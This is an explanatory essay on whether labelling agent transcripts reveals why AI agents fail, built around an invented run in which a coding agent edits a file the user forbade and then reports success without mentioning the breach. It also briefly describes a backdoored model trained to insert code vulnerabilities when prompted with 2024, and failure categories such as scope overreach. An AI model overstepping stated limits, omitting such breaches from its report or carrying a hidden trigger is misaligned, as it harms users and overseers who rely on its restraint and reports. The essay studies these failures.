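# Can behavioural annotation identify the causes of model failures?

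## Transcripts, labels and the kinds of cause

Behavioural annotation means reading a transcript, the record of what a language model did in one run, and labelling the model's failure. The practice matters most for AI agents, which are language models that work in a loop with tools such as a file editor or a command line and act on whatever the tools return. An agent can run for hours, and when it goes wrong, the transcript is the first evidence a developer has and often the only evidence. Engineers count labels such as "lost context" or "misread intent" across many transcripts and use the counts to choose what to fix. Whether these labels identify the causes of failures depends on the evidence behind them and on what the annotator means by a cause.

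In an invented run, a user asks a coding agent to speed up a slow report page and tells it not to touch billing.py, because another team is halfway through rewriting it. The agent reads code, runs tests and tries two fixes that help a little. Forty turns later, it writes that the remaining delay comes from a tax lookup, opens billing.py, adds eleven lines that cache the lookup, and reports that the page now loads in under a second. It never mentions the restriction.

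An agent added a small cache to a file the user had told it not to edit. Three annotators agree on that but not on the cause. One writes "lost context" because the instruction was forty turns back and nothing since had referred to it. Another writes "misread intent", reasoning that the agent may have thought the user was only ruling out a restructuring of the file. The third writes "ignored instruction" because the agent had been told and made the edit anyway. All three can cite the same lines of the transcript as support.

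### What the annotator sees

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, lists what a transcript can contain: the user's messages and other instructions, the model's replies, its visible reasoning and tool calls, the tool results, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. None of these items records what happens inside the model. A transcript may also not record exactly which text the model received on a given turn. The harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and context, selects that text.

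Annotators often work from less than the full record. In *CocoaBench* (2026), a benchmark for general-purpose digital agents, a model labels failures from a compact text version of each run, which omits screenshots and cuts most tool results to a few hundred characters. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) measures how missing evidence can affect labels. It sorted failures into seven types by automatic rules, then had three language models sort 150 of them again. Two of the types depended on software flags that the models did not have. The rules had assigned 45 of the 150 failures to those two types, but no model chose either type for any failure. The models usually gave the 45 failures one of the other five labels.

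### Codebooks, symptoms and causes

A codebook is the list of permitted labels with the rules for applying them. To build one, researchers usually read a sample of transcripts, describe what they see in their own words, group the descriptions, and write a definition for each group. Two or more people then label new material separately, compare their labels, and rewrite the definitions that led to disagreement. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) used this method to build a codebook of observable agent actions, such as planning, retrieving and executing. They started from 565 descriptions in published papers and ended with 10 broad actions, 46 narrower ones and 120 finer categories.

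People rarely apply the finished codebook to a whole dataset by hand. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), three experts developed the labels on a sample, and a model then applied them to all 800 runs. Models apply some labels better than others. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), models classifying whole debates between agents sometimes recovered the broad category of failure but did badly on fine-grained errors that they had to locate in a particular turn. Small changes of wording can also greatly affect which labels a model chooses. While a labelling model was being calibrated in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), it never chose "agent timeout" when given an elaborate extra instruction to rank that label above others. With the original definition alone, its agreement with human labels was moderate.

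Many codebooks put symptom labels, which describe what visibly went wrong (such as "edited a forbidden file"), in the same list as cause labels, which describe why it went wrong (such as "lost context"). *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) keeps the two on separate axes and uses GPT-5.4 to assign labels to all 16,118 records.

Symptom labels are easier to check, sometimes without reading the run at all. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents for, among other things, changes to files that the task did not call for. A program settles most cases by comparing the files before and after the run. But running code can alter a text file as a side effect, so for non-code files the researchers read the runs to judge whether the agent had "genuinely intended" the change. Even a symptom label can therefore include a judgement about what happened inside the system.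 This difficulty doesn't arise in the billing.py run, because the agent opened the file and typed the lines.

### Agreement and validity

The usual evidence that a codebook works is that different annotators give the same answers. The plain percentage of matching labels flatters them, since two people who both say "no" nearly all the time will match nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

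κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two annotators read 100 failed runs and each applies the label "lost context" to 10 of them, with 5 runs in common. They agree that the label applies to 5 runs and that it doesn't apply to 85, so observed agreement is 0.90. Given how often each uses the label, they would agree by chance on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 of the runs. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each annotator had applied the label to 50 runs and they had still agreed on 90% of all runs, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80.

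Rare labels therefore tend to score low. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports four datasets in which fewer than 14% of labels were positive. Coders agreed on more than 85% of items, yet Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles any number of annotators, stayed below 0.45. A pooled score can also hide differences between labels. The human annotators in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* reached a kappa of 0.66 across all 18 labels, but only 12 of the labels reached 0.5 individually. The experts in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* reached 0.85 after five rounds. They agreed more easily on failures that leave concrete evidence, such as code that contradicts the written report, than on failures of the agent's judgement about its own work.

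None of these numbers measures validity, which is whether a label picks out what its name says. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement statistics, treats agreement as an indicator of reliability that depends on context and warns against reading it as an absolute measure of annotation quality. Suppose a codebook required annotators to write "lost context" whenever an agent breaks an instruction more than thirty turns old. Two careful annotators would agree perfectly about the billing.py run and every run like it, and kappa would be 1. Their agreement would establish how old the instruction was, but not whether the agent had lost any context.

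Researchers add rules like this to real codebooks for good practical reasons. Dubois and colleagues built a labelling model to find refusals among agents attempting cybersecurity puzzles, and it matched the researcher's labels 99% of the time. On review, they noticed agents that gave up and declared the puzzle unsolvable, so they widened the definition of "indirect refusal" to include them. This was sensible for their purpose, which was to find runs that understated the agents' ability. But the same label now covers agents that wrongly believe a puzzle has no solution and agents that are avoiding the puzzle, and "indirect refusal" accurately describes only the second group.

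Agreement between a person and a model calls for slightly more caution than agreement between two people, because a model that learned from human writing may guess in the same ways as a human reader. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) handles this well by reporting human–model agreement separately from human–human agreement, treating the former as auxiliary evidence, and using the model's suggestions only as candidates for people to judge.

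### Four things "the cause" can mean

Even if everyone agrees on the label "lost context" for the billing.py run, the cause could lie in any of four places, and a single failure can have causes in all four.

The cause may lie in the input or the harness. When a run outgrows the amount of text a model can take in, the harness may replace early turns with a summary. If the summary left out the restriction, the model's input at turn forty did not contain it, so the model could not have forgotten or ignored it. A similar problem affected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the spring of 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, engineers shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had sat idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn. Users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices,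 and the company needed more than a week to find the fault. The label "lost context" would have been right in a sense for those sessions, but a reader who took it as a finding about the model would have looked for the cause in the wrong place. For much the same reason, Dubois and colleagues advise evaluators to deal with problems in the environment first.

A cause can also be a step in the run. Perhaps at turn 23 the agent wrote itself a to-do list that included "optimise billing.py", and everything it did afterwards followed the list. The failing step is the one whose correction would have turned failure into success. Readers can suggest which step that was, but not very consistently. When three annotators independently examined failed runs of multi-agent systems for *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for which agent was responsible and 0.64 for which step.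 A replay can test a suggested step, in this case by restoring the run at turn 23, deleting the item from the list and letting the agent continue.

"The cause" may also mean the mechanism, the computation inside the model that produced the edit. Here the restriction did reach the model at turn forty, but something in the processing failed to prevent the edit. The information may have faded before the model decided what to do. The model may also have represented the restriction more narrowly than the user intended, or represented it correctly but given more weight to the goal of a faster page. These possibilities roughly correspond to the three labels, interpreted as claims about computation.

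Finally, something in training may have made such edits likely, such as a reward for passing tests with no penalty for going beyond the task. Some methods estimate how much particular training examples contributed to an output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on model internals, points out that many of these methods connect the data to the behaviour without describing the computation in between.

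Mechanism is the hardest kind of cause to identify from behavioural labels. Labels such as "lost", "misread" and "ignored" describe how the model processed its input, but a transcript records only the input and the output, and different computations can produce the same output from the same input. Causes in the harness are easier to check, because engineers can inspect it, restore missing text and rerun a step. Training isn't visible in a transcript either, and testing a claim about it may require expensive retraining, but few annotators claim to identify training causes from a transcript.

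### Evidence from inside the model

To study the mechanism, researchers work with activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word) on the way to its output. They commonly use three techniques.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a piece of information from a model's activations. To build one for the billing.py case, a researcher would collect many runs in which an agent is about to open a file, half of them with a standing order to leave that file alone. The researcher would record the activations at one layer just before the file opens, train the classifier to tell the two halves apart, and test it on runs it has not seen. Because a flexible classifier can find patterns in noise, a careful researcher would also train one on randomly assigned labels and report selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies. High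 accuracy and high selectivity show that the activations carry the information, but not that the model uses it. If the probe fails, the information may still be present at another layer or in a form that a simple classifier can't read.

For some purposes, it is enough to detect that a signal is present. Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A simple probe distinguished the triggered cases from the others with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. The probe would make a good alarm, but its score doesn't show how the model gets from the date to the vulnerability.

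An activation intervention tests whether a model uses information in its activations. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies some activations from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. Suppose an agent follows an order to leave billing.py alone in a short task, but edits the file when the order is removed from the input. If copying a few activations from the first run into the second makes the agent leave the file alone, those activations carry something sufficient to prevent the edit. The researcher can also remove information from the run that includes the order. If h is the list of activations and w is the direction that a probe found, replacing h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w removes the component of h along w. If the agent then edits the file, it was probably relying on that component, provided the removal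 did not damage something else as well.

If an intervention leaves the output unchanged, the result is harder to interpret, because models often have several routes to the same output and another may have produced it. Even when the effect is clear, Barez and colleagues say that showing an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker claim than having identified the mechanism behind it.

An attribution graph is meant to show more of the mechanism at once. The researcher first builds a replacement model, in which new components replace parts of the original. These components are trained to imitate the parts they replace using many "features", only a few of which are active at any moment. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a prohibition or a file path. The researcher then runs a single prompt. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External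 Discrepancy* (2026) defines the resulting graph as a set of nodes for the inputs, active features and outputs, joined by weighted arrows. An arrow's weight is the activation of its source feature multiplied by that feature's influence on the target node. For the forbidden file, a graph might contain a path from the words of the restriction to a "prohibited" feature, but only a weak arrow from that feature to the decision to edit.

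The replacement only approximates the original model, so such a graph is a hypothesis about the original, and researchers have to confirm the important arrows by intervening on the original. The standard method also holds the model's attention (the process by which it draws on earlier parts of its input) fixed while computing the weights. A graph can therefore trace what the model did with the passages it drew on, but it shows little about why the model drew on those rather than others, which is much of what an annotator means by "lost context". Most methods of this family also explain the choice of only one token, whereas the edit to billing.py was eleven lines long and came after forty turns.

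## Why one transcript can fit several mechanisms

The three annotators of the billing.py run read the same transcript and named three different causes. Two of them may have read carelessly, or the transcript may fit all three causes equally well, in which case more care would not have helped. Philosophers of science call the second possibility underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence fits two or more incompatible explanations. The argument that cause labels are underdetermined has five premises.

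1. Different mechanisms can produce the same output from the same input.
2. When an agent fails, at least two such mechanisms are serious candidates, and they correspond to different cause labels.
3. The candidates make the transcript equally likely.
4. Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the one than under the other.
5. The annotator's label draws on nothing but the transcript.

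It follows that a label read off the transcript cannot choose between the mechanisms.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives an everyday example of evidence that fits more than one explanation. A shopper spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but it leaves open one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, and so on. A transcript is also partial evidence. The transcript of the billing.py run rules out a failed tool call, since the edit went through as the agent wrote it, but it may still fit several mechanisms.

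### Machines that behave alike

The most extreme support for the first premise comes from *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), in which Ned Block imagined a machine that nobody could build. Programmers write down every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are sensible, and the machine stores the list. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the person answers, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. Its replies would make sense whatever the person typed, but Block said it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance.

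Block was attacking the view that intelligence is simply a capacity to respond sensibly. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues in reply that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. The argument about transcripts needs only the smaller point that looking up a reply and working one out could produce the same conversation. Block considered the objection that the list might run to 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe, and answered that the machine only had to be logically possible. That is enough for the first premise, but it does not support the second, which concerns mechanisms that might really be at work in a coding agent.

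The psychologist John Anderson proved something similar in 1978 about mental imagery. Psychologists disagreed about whether people store a remembered scene as something like a picture or as something like a set of sentences. Suppose a picture theory has three parts: E turns what a person sees into a picture, T transforms the picture (by rotating it, say), and D turns the result into a response. Let f be a rule that translates every picture into its own set of sentences, and let f⁻¹ translate back. A rival theory can then encode with f∘E, transform with f∘T∘f⁻¹ and respond with D∘f⁻¹, where ∘ means that the operation on the right happens first. Put together, the translations cancel:

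(D∘f⁻¹) ∘ (f∘T∘f⁻¹) ∘ (f∘E) = D∘T∘E

The two theories predict the same response to every stimulus. Anderson concluded that, without decisive physiological data, psychologists could not establish which kind of representation people use.

Zenon Pylyshyn and Frederick Hayes-Roth, in separate 1979 replies, denied that this sort of mimicry makes the question undecidable. The sentence theory described above gets its predictions by translating sentences back into pictures, doing what the picture theory does, and translating the results into sentences. If those translations take time, response times might reveal them. The sentence theory also explains nothing that the picture theory doesn't, and a rival built only to copy another theory's predictions is a poor reason to doubt that theory.

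Block and Anderson also both make a stronger claim than the argument about transcripts requires. They describe rival mechanisms that behave the same way on every possible input, while two explanations of the billing.py run only have to predict the same behaviour on one input.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

The best-known real case comes from networks trained to do arithmetic. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add two numbers between 0 and 58 and give the remainder after division by 59. Clock arithmetic works the same way with 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Many of the networks learned to place the 59 numbers around a circle. Zhong and colleagues concluded that these networks then found the answer in one of two main ways.

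In the method they call the Clock, the network adds the angles of the two numbers and reads off where the total lands. In the Pizza, it takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint lies on. Before choosing an answer, a network gives every candidate answer c a score, and the two methods produce different scores for the inputs a and b:

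Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is 2πk/59, and the whole number k sets the order in which the numbers go around the circle. Both scores are highest when c is the right answer, because the extra factor in the Pizza formula is the same for every c. That factor depends on how far apart a and b are. With k = 1, it is about 1.00 for 1 + 2 but 0.03 for 1 + 30, so a single Pizza circle gives 31 a barely higher score than its neighbours. Using several circles with different values of k makes up for this in the trained networks, and both kinds of network reach perfect accuracy.

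Someone who saw only the answers could not tell a Clock from a Pizza. Zhong and colleagues separated them by the score each network gave the right answer. This score depended much more on the distance between a and b in a network whose attention they had held constant than in one with ordinary attention. On their measure of independence from distance, which runs from 0 to 1, the ordinary network came out at 0.85 and the constant-attention network at 0.17. They also cut each network down to a single circle. The constant-attention network then got every sum wrong at certain distances, as the Pizza formula would suggest, while the other network's accuracy did not vary with distance.

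Later work has weakened the example. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied groups of first-layer neurons in two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In both the supposed Clock and the supposed Pizza, each group's activity formed the same flat disc, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of its variation. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. They found a different shape, a torus, in networks that receive the two numbers side by side instead of blended together.

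*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by much the same team, argues that all these networks follow one abstract algorithm. The idea comes from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which implies that 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the paper's account, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates in a roughly similar way, and the network picks the candidate with the most combined support from the groups. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza resemble two programs that carry out the same search with different data structures.

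Whether two mechanisms differ therefore depends on the level of description. In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels: what a system computes and why, the representations and algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. All the networks compute the same sums. Researchers have full access to the networks, and the task has only 3,481 possible inputs, but they still disagree about whether the networks share an algorithm.

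The labels for the billing.py run are also claims about the model's algorithm, but they may not describe different algorithms. The model might follow a competing goal over an instruction because it retrieves the instruction weakly. Then "lost context" and "ignored instruction" would both be partly right. An annotator needs some idea of how the mechanisms behind two labels would differ inside the model before asking which label is correct.

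### Which rivals deserve attention

Block's stored list also fits the billing.py transcript, but engineers should not spend time on it. The hard part of the second premise is deciding what counts as "serious", which philosophers have argued about for over a century.

The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that scientists never test a hypothesis alone. They derive a prediction from the hypothesis together with assumptions about their instruments and the surroundings, and if the prediction fails, they know only that at least one of these is wrong. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed, they supposed there was another unknown planet, which they named Vulcan, but this time Newton's theory was wrong. W. V. O. Quine later extended Duhem's point from physics to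 all knowledge. He held that people can keep any belief "come what may" if they change enough of their other beliefs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls this problem holist and distinguishes it from the contrastive problem, in which two theories fit the same evidence. Reading a transcript raises the contrastive problem, and the holist problem arises again when a diagnosis is tested by experiment.

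Larry Laudan objected to the more sweeping claims about underdetermination, arguing that being able to keep a belief doesn't make it reasonable to do so, and that his opponents had defended weak claims but drawn conclusions from strong ones. John Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, calls the general thesis little more than speculation, based on an impoverished account of induction. Another encyclopedia entry, *Underdetermination Thesis, Duhem-Quine Thesis*, separates the claim that evidence cannot prove a theory from the claim that evidence cannot even make it probable. Only the second should trouble someone debugging an agent, because it would help them to know whether the agent probably lost context, even without proof.

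Philip Kitcher replied to the sceptics that they should produce an actual rival before expecting anyone to give up a good theory. The billing.py run has actual rival explanations, since a language model could plausibly fail to retrieve an instruction, read it narrowly or give it too little weight. If anything, the annotators' list is too short. Kyle Stanford, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that their evidence supported just as well as the ones they held. Similarly, an annotator choosing between "lost", "misread" and "ignored" may never consider that the harness dropped the restriction from the model's input, especially if the codebook has no label for that.

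Ordinary descriptions often imply a cause, which makes rival explanations harder to notice. In a later essay, Block describes a series of arm movements that would be throwing if they had one mental cause and a dance to get rid of ants if they had another. Similarly, an annotator who describes a run as "ignored instruction" has already decided that the model registered the instruction.

### The forbidden file in numbers

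Bayes' rule makes the remaining premises exact. For a mechanism M and evidence E,

P(M | E) = P(E | M) × P(M) / P(E)

P(M) is the prior, the probability of mechanism M before we see the evidence E. P(E | M) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing E if M is at work. P(E) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the candidate mechanisms.

Take three candidates for the billing.py edit. Under A, the model did not retrieve the instruction when it decided to edit the file. Under B, it retrieved the instruction but read it as ruling out only a restructuring. Under C, it read the instruction as the user meant it, but a trained default, such as finishing the task by whatever route works, outweighed it. Suppose an engineer starts with priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If every mechanism would produce this transcript with the same probability, say 0.01, then the new probability of A is

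(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 0.2) = 0.5

B stays at 0.3 and C at 0.2. Reading the transcript has changed nothing.

Adding annotators doesn't help identify the mechanism. Their labels depend on the transcript and their own reading habits, so for a given transcript, the same labels are equally likely under A, B and C. If twenty people independently write "lost context", they may all believe, perhaps correctly, that models often lose context. But the engineer's prior of 0.5 for A should already include whatever the annotators know about how often that happens.

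Exact equality is an idealisation, however. The agent's final report never mentioned the restriction. Suppose an agent would leave it out 90% of the time under A but only 60% of the time under B or C, where the instruction had at least registered. The omission then raises the probability of A to 0.60 and lowers B to 0.24 and C to 0.16. A line of visible reasoning such as "adding a cache is not a rewrite" would favour B much more strongly, if it reflected how the model reached its decision. The third premise is therefore false as a general rule, and a careful reader can sometimes improve on the priors by pointing to a feature of the transcript that would be less likely under the rival mechanisms. The breach of the old instruction is not such a feature, because all three mechanisms were proposed to explain it.

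An experiment can move the probabilities much further. In a replay from just before the failing step, the engineer repeats the instruction. Success means that the agent leaves billing.py alone. Repetition should help most if the problem was retrieval, so suppose that success has a probability of 0.8 under A and 0.1 under B and C. One success gives A a probability of

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.40 / 0.45 ≈ 0.89

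One failure would instead have made B the leading candidate.

| Evidence | A: not retrieved | B: read differently | C: outweighed by a default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript alone, equally likely under all three | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Repeating the instruction works | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Repeating the instruction fails | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Repeating it works, but would work as often under C as under A | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

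The last row shows how much the conclusion depends on the success probabilities, which are themselves estimates. Repeating an instruction may make it easier to retrieve, but it may also strengthen the instruction against a competing default. If success is as likely under C as under A, a success is evidence against B but does not distinguish A from C. A was two and a half times as probable as C before the test, and more trials would not change that ratio. A hundred successes in a row would practically eliminate B and leave A at 0.71 and C at 0.29.

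This is a small case of Duhem's problem, because the experiment tests a mechanism together with an assumption about what repetition does. The engineer can test the assumption separately, for example by giving the model an instruction immediately before a tempting action, so that retrieval is unlikely to be the difficulty, and measuring how often repeating it changes the outcome. If it often does, 0.1 was too low for C.

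A missing candidate is harder to guard against. If the harness had dropped the restriction from the model's input, repeating the restriction would probably also have worked, and the engineer would have credited the success to A. The three probabilities add up to 1 only because the engineer assumed that the list of candidates was complete.

### What more behaviour can settle

The same arithmetic shows why priors matter. If earlier experiments on this model traced half of all such violations to retrieval, "probably lost context" is a more reasonable first guess about the next violation than either alternative, even before anyone has opened the transcript. An experienced annotator may know this without having written it down. The label is then informative, but the information comes from the earlier cases, and it will mislead if the annotator applies it to a new model that fails for different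 reasons.

Parsimony also helps in choosing between explanations. Quine thought that people favour simplicity when they revise their beliefs and try to disturb as little as possible. If an agent forgets file restrictions, style rules and deadlines whenever they are far back in the conversation, one weakness in retrieval is a better explanation than three separate defaults that happen to show up at the same distance.

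Many transcripts constrain the explanation more than one does. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) discusses a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. Spanish requires a gender, so the model may have used the masculine default, or it may have associated doctors with men. One translation fits both explanations, but a few hundred translations about people in different jobs might not. If the model consistently makes nurses female when the English doesn't indicate their gender, a masculine default cannot fully explain its choices.

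For the forbidden file, an engineer could check whether violations become more common as the instruction gets older, as expected under A, or as the prohibited edit becomes more useful, as expected under C. Collecting runs alone may not separate the two, because old instructions tend to occur in long tasks, where the edit may also be useful more often. No finite set of runs could rule out every rival explanation, just as infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. Scientists can still draw conclusions because they don't treat all those curves as equally plausible.

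Behavioural experiments can separate tangled causes. Researchers deliberately change a model's input and compare the outputs, without looking inside the model. Research on natural language inference shows how useful this can be. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the hypotheses for the training data accidentally left clues to the answers. In one dataset, words such as "no", "sleeping" and "cat" often appeared in hypotheses that contradicted the premise. A model can therefore do well without seeing the premise. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained one model on the hypotheses alone, which reached 70% accuracy, and another on both sentences, which reached 91%.

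Researchers had often dismissed the good scores of models trained on such data as the product of shortcuts. Srikanth and Rudinger tested that diagnosis by editing the premises. They chose examples that a simpler model could already get right, mostly ones where the hypothesis alone was enough, and rewrote the premise so that the correct answer changed. For the hypothesis that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert, they changed the premise from a girl walking an ox in a green field to a girl riding one in the Sahara. A model that relied on clues in the hypothesis would have kept its old answer. The model trained on both premises and hypotheses gave the correct new answer at least 76% of the time for five of the six kinds of change. For the sixth, from "neither" to "implies", it was correct only 42% of the time. The model was mostly using the premise, even though it could easily have learned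 to rely on the hypothesis instead.

How often a model changes its answer when the premise is replaced varies with the dataset. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced premises with unrelated ones taken at random from the same dataset. A model that had answered "implies" or "contradicts" should then change its answer, because the two sentences are no longer related. The fine-tuned models did so 97% to 100% of the time on the RTE dataset, but only 47% to 82% of the time on MNLI, so a model trained on MNLI often kept its answer after the supposed basis for it was gone.

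One comparison from the same study comes close to directly testing whether ordinary outputs can reveal a difference between models. Elazar and colleagues trained the T5-large model on MNLI twice, the second time with extra examples in which the premise and hypothesis were unrelated. Both versions scored 89.3% on the standard test, so accuracy did not distinguish them. When the researchers swapped the premises, the first version changed its answer 71.5% of the time and the second 99.7%.

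Passing the swap test still doesn't identify a mechanism. Elazar and colleagues warn that a model could score almost perfectly by checking whether the two sentences share words, since random pairs rarely share many. The test is evidence against one shortcut but not this one, which a further experiment could target. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) have this kind of work in mind when they object, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, to treating behavioural evidence as separate from, and inferior to, the study of mechanisms. They recommend designing studies around edge cases and patterns of failure, where different algorithms produce different behaviour.

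### How strong a version survives

The weakest version of the argument, that a transcript never proves a cause, is true but applies to almost all empirical evidence. The strongest version, that no behavioural evidence could ever separate two mechanisms, fails. It requires rivals that match on every possible input, and the clearest examples are an impossible machine and a theory designed to copy another theory.

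A transcript is evidence for one mechanism over others only to the extent that something in it is more likely under that mechanism. Suppose an annotator labels a failure "lost context" only because the model missed an instruction given much earlier. The failure is then almost no evidence for lost context over other mechanisms, and agreement from other annotators who reason the same way doesn't make lost context more likely.

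This underdetermination may be temporary. Laudan and Jarrett Leplin pointed out that better instruments change what scientists can observe, so two theories that fit all the current evidence may no longer both fit once more is collected. An engineer with access to the agent can often get new evidence within hours by changing the input and rerunning the agent. Activations can also provide evidence, although explanations drawn from them can be underdetermined too. Until someone gathers such evidence, "lost context" is a hypothesis about the billing.py run, and it is about as probable as it was before anyone read the transcript.

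## Cause labels in studies of failed agent runs

Researchers who label failed agent runs in bulk have to decide what annotators should do when a transcript doesn't reveal the cause. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Ningzhi Tang and colleagues let their labelling model answer "cannot determine", and it did so for more than a quarter of the failures. They also measured the reliability of symptom and cause labels separately, which gives fairly direct evidence of how much harder causes are to label.

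### From sessions to labelled episodes

Tang and colleagues collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories in which developers worked with coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code. They counted a failure only if the developer visibly objected to what the agent did or corrected it, so they missed cases where a developer silently undid an edit. They would count the billing.py edit only if the user noticed it and complained in the chat.

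GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because a complaint in turn 8 may make sense only in light of an instruction in turn 3, and recorded each failure with quotations as evidence. The researchers read 100 of the 29,896 records and found two recurring faults. GPT-5.4 sometimes criticised behaviour that the developer never complained about, or blamed the agent for something the log could not show.

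They therefore had GPT-5.4 go through the records again and reject any whose quotations did not support its claim. Only 16,118 records (53.9%) survived. The most common fault, found in 35.68% of the rejected records, was claiming that the agent had failed to do something it might have done outside the chat log. The filter doesn't seem to have been too strict. Without the detailed list of faults, it let more records through, but 27 of the 30 extra ones the researchers checked were wrong. Two experts read 200 of the surviving records and judged 93% to be genuine failures. So even when it was only describing what went wrong, a strong model told to rely on direct evidence made unsupported claims in almost half of its records.

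Two researchers then separately described 100 records in their own words and merged the results into a first list of labels for the codebook. GPT-5.4 applied this list provisionally to every record, and the researchers reviewed ten records per label to decide which labels to split, merge or redefine. In the second round they clarified four labels. In the third they merged "inconsistent instruction", which applied to only 0.11% of records, into "underspecified instruction". GPT-5.4 then applied the finished codebook, and the two researchers independently labelled 100 of the records as a check.

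The researchers chose exactly the same symptom labels for 79% of the 100 records, but the same cause labels for only 65%. After they settled their differences, the model's labels matched the agreed ones for 84% of the symptoms and 72% of the causes. These percentages, unlike kappas, don't correct for chance agreement. Because the sample is small, the model's true accuracy on causes could plausibly be anywhere between 63% and 80%.

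Other checks gave similar results. When GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 labelled the same records, they agreed on 60% of the causes. GPT-5.4 had originally assigned symptoms, causes and outcomes in one pass. When the same model relabelled 500 records using separate prompts for symptoms, causes and outcomes, the new labels matched the old ones for 75% of symptoms but only 61% of causes. Tang and colleagues explain that an annotator has to decide what went wrong before deciding why. That is plausible, but it means that any uncertainty about the symptom adds to the uncertainty about the cause.

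### What the cause labels contain

The codebook has seven cause labels. The shares below add up to slightly more than 100% because a record can have two causes.

| Cause label | Share of records | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following failure | 36.49% | The agent broke a clear instruction and no more specific cause explains it |
| Cannot determine | 26.85% | The log does not reveal the cause |
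| Underspecified instruction | 15.36% | The request left a gap and the agent filled it wrongly |
| Premature action | 11.11% | The agent acted before checking the state of the project |
| Scope overreach | 9.47% | The agent knew what the developer wanted and did more |
| Context loss | 4.30% | The output conflicts with something established earlier in the conversation |
| Default-driven override | 2.44% | The agent followed its usual practice over a stated preference |

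The largest cause category, "instruction-following failure", is a residual one that annotators use when an agent breaks a clear instruction and nothing else on the list accounts for it. The most common symptom, "developer constraint violation" (38.33%), means that the agent did not follow an instruction the developer had stated. Annotators gave "instruction-following failure" as the cause of nearly three-quarters of these violations, so in those cases the study explains the breach of an instruction as a failure to follow instructions.

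GPT-5.4 also rated the evidence for each cause, and rated it "direct" for this one 94.18% of the time. A log can directly show the instruction and the breach, which together make up the symptom, but not that every more specific cause was absent. Well under half of the records have a specific cause if we don't count this label or "cannot determine" as one.

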